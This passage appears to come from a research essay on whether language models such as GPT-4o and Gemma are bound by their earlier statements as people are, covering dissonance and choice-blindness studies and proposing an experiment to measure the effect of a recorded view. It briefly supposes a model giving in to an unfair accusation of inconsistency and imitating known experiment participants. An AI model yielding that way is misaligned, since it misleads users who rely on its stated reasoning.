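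About three-quarters of the gap was present even when GPT-4o had no choice. Lehr and colleagues acknowledge that this is unlike people, and suggest that a favourable essay in the conversation may simply make favourable text more likely afterwards. Cummins, Elson and Hussey (2025), in *Cognitive dissonance in large language models is neither cognitive nor dissonant*, think such explanations are enough. In their own test, an essay's slant affected GPT-4o's ratings regardless of who had written it. They add that seemingly irrelevant details of a prompt can have extreme effects, so GPT-4o could respond differently to the word "choose" without having anything like a self. In *Reply to Cummins et al.* (2025), Lehr and colleagues say that new data invalidate the critics' experimental claim.

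Even if the critics are right about authorship, this explains only the part of the effect that doesn't depend on choice. The extra effect of choice could come from imitation, however. *Recognition, Simulation, and Refusal* (2026) warns that a model may recognise a famous experiment and behave as its participants are known to behave. GPT-4o's training text almost certainly included many accounts of these essay experiments and of how free choice affects the result. The paper recommends leaving out any mention of what the experiment tests and replacing the familiar content with new content. If the effect of choice survived both changes, it would be much harder to dismiss as imitation.

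### Three ways to be bound

An earlier statement can constrain what an agent does next because the agent can still read it, because making the statement changed the agent in a lasting way, or because others hold the agent to it.

Both people and models can be constrained by earlier text they can still see. The manager can reread her notes, and a model processes whatever is in its conversation. The results for Gemma and GPT-4o are all of this kind, because the earlier exchange was still in the conversation when each model gave its second response. The effect can outlast one conversation if software saves the text and supplies it again later. ChatGPT has such a feature, called memory, which Lehr and colleagues switched off for their first study.

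The change in Strandberg's participants was more lasting, since some of the effect remained after a week even though they had no record to consult. A person may change this way simply by speaking, but a model's earlier statements can do this to it only if developers train it on them.

Other people can also hold the manager to her word. A colleague can point out an inconsistency, the director can pass her over for promotion, and she may behave consistently because she expects this. A user can quote a model's earlier statement back to it, and the model may correct itself. But a model that gives in to a coin-tossing adviser might give in as readily to an unfair accusation of inconsistency. When a model doesn't do what it said it would, the consequences fall mainly on the firm that uses it and the company that built it, though either can change or replace the model.

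When an agent deliberates about a single choice, its conclusion has to last only until it makes that choice. The manager can keep her conclusion in memory or in notes, and a model can refer back to the text of its own. A lasting change in the agent matters if today's thinking is to guide next month's appointments. People have a real advantage there, but an agent that doesn't change in this way can still deliberate today. Being held to one's word can prompt more deliberation while a choice is still open, but it isn't a way of weighing reasons. It mostly affects how far others can trust the agent.

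Being bound to a position can also get in the way of deliberation. When Gemma keeps an answer because it is labelled as its own, or a participant defends a position because the screen says she took it, both are relying on ownership instead of a reason. An agent deliberates better if it is bound by its reasons, so that it applies them to new cases and revises them when someone raises a good objection.

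### A test of the claimed difference

Researchers could ask people and models whether experience or qualifications should count for more in a particular job. They would then show each participant a record of its answer, with the recorded view chosen at random, and ask for an explanation. Later, everyone would judge new pairs in which one applicant has more experience and the other has better qualifications. The effect of the recorded view would be

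B = P(E | record favours experience) − P(E | record favours qualifications)

where E means choosing the more experienced applicant. B is 0 if the record made no difference and 1 if it settled every choice. The calculation should include participants who corrected the record, because leaving them out would bring back the selection problem in Strandberg's comparison.

People would judge the new pairs after a week, half with their recorded view and explanation in front of them and half from memory. Models would judge the pairs in a new conversation that includes their recorded view and explanation. Testing models without this material would be uninformative, because nothing carries over between conversations and B would have to be zero.

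The researchers would also need to identify what kind of influence they were measuring. In some runs, they would attribute the record to someone else. If B stayed the same, the agent would be following a text rather than keeping to its own stated view. In other runs, they would raise either a sound or an irrelevant objection to the recorded view, in equally firm language, and see which changed later choices.

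The claim that people are answerable to their reasons and machines are not would be wrong for models with a saved record if those models applied their stated view to new applicants as consistently as people did, followed it less when it came from somebody else, and gave it up only for the sound objection. The remaining difference would be that a model needs someone to keep its records. The claim could also be wrong about people. If B were close to zero for people working from memory, except when they expected a colleague to compare their choices with what they had said, they would be responding to supervision rather than regulating themselves in the way Peters describes, and a firm can supervise a model too.
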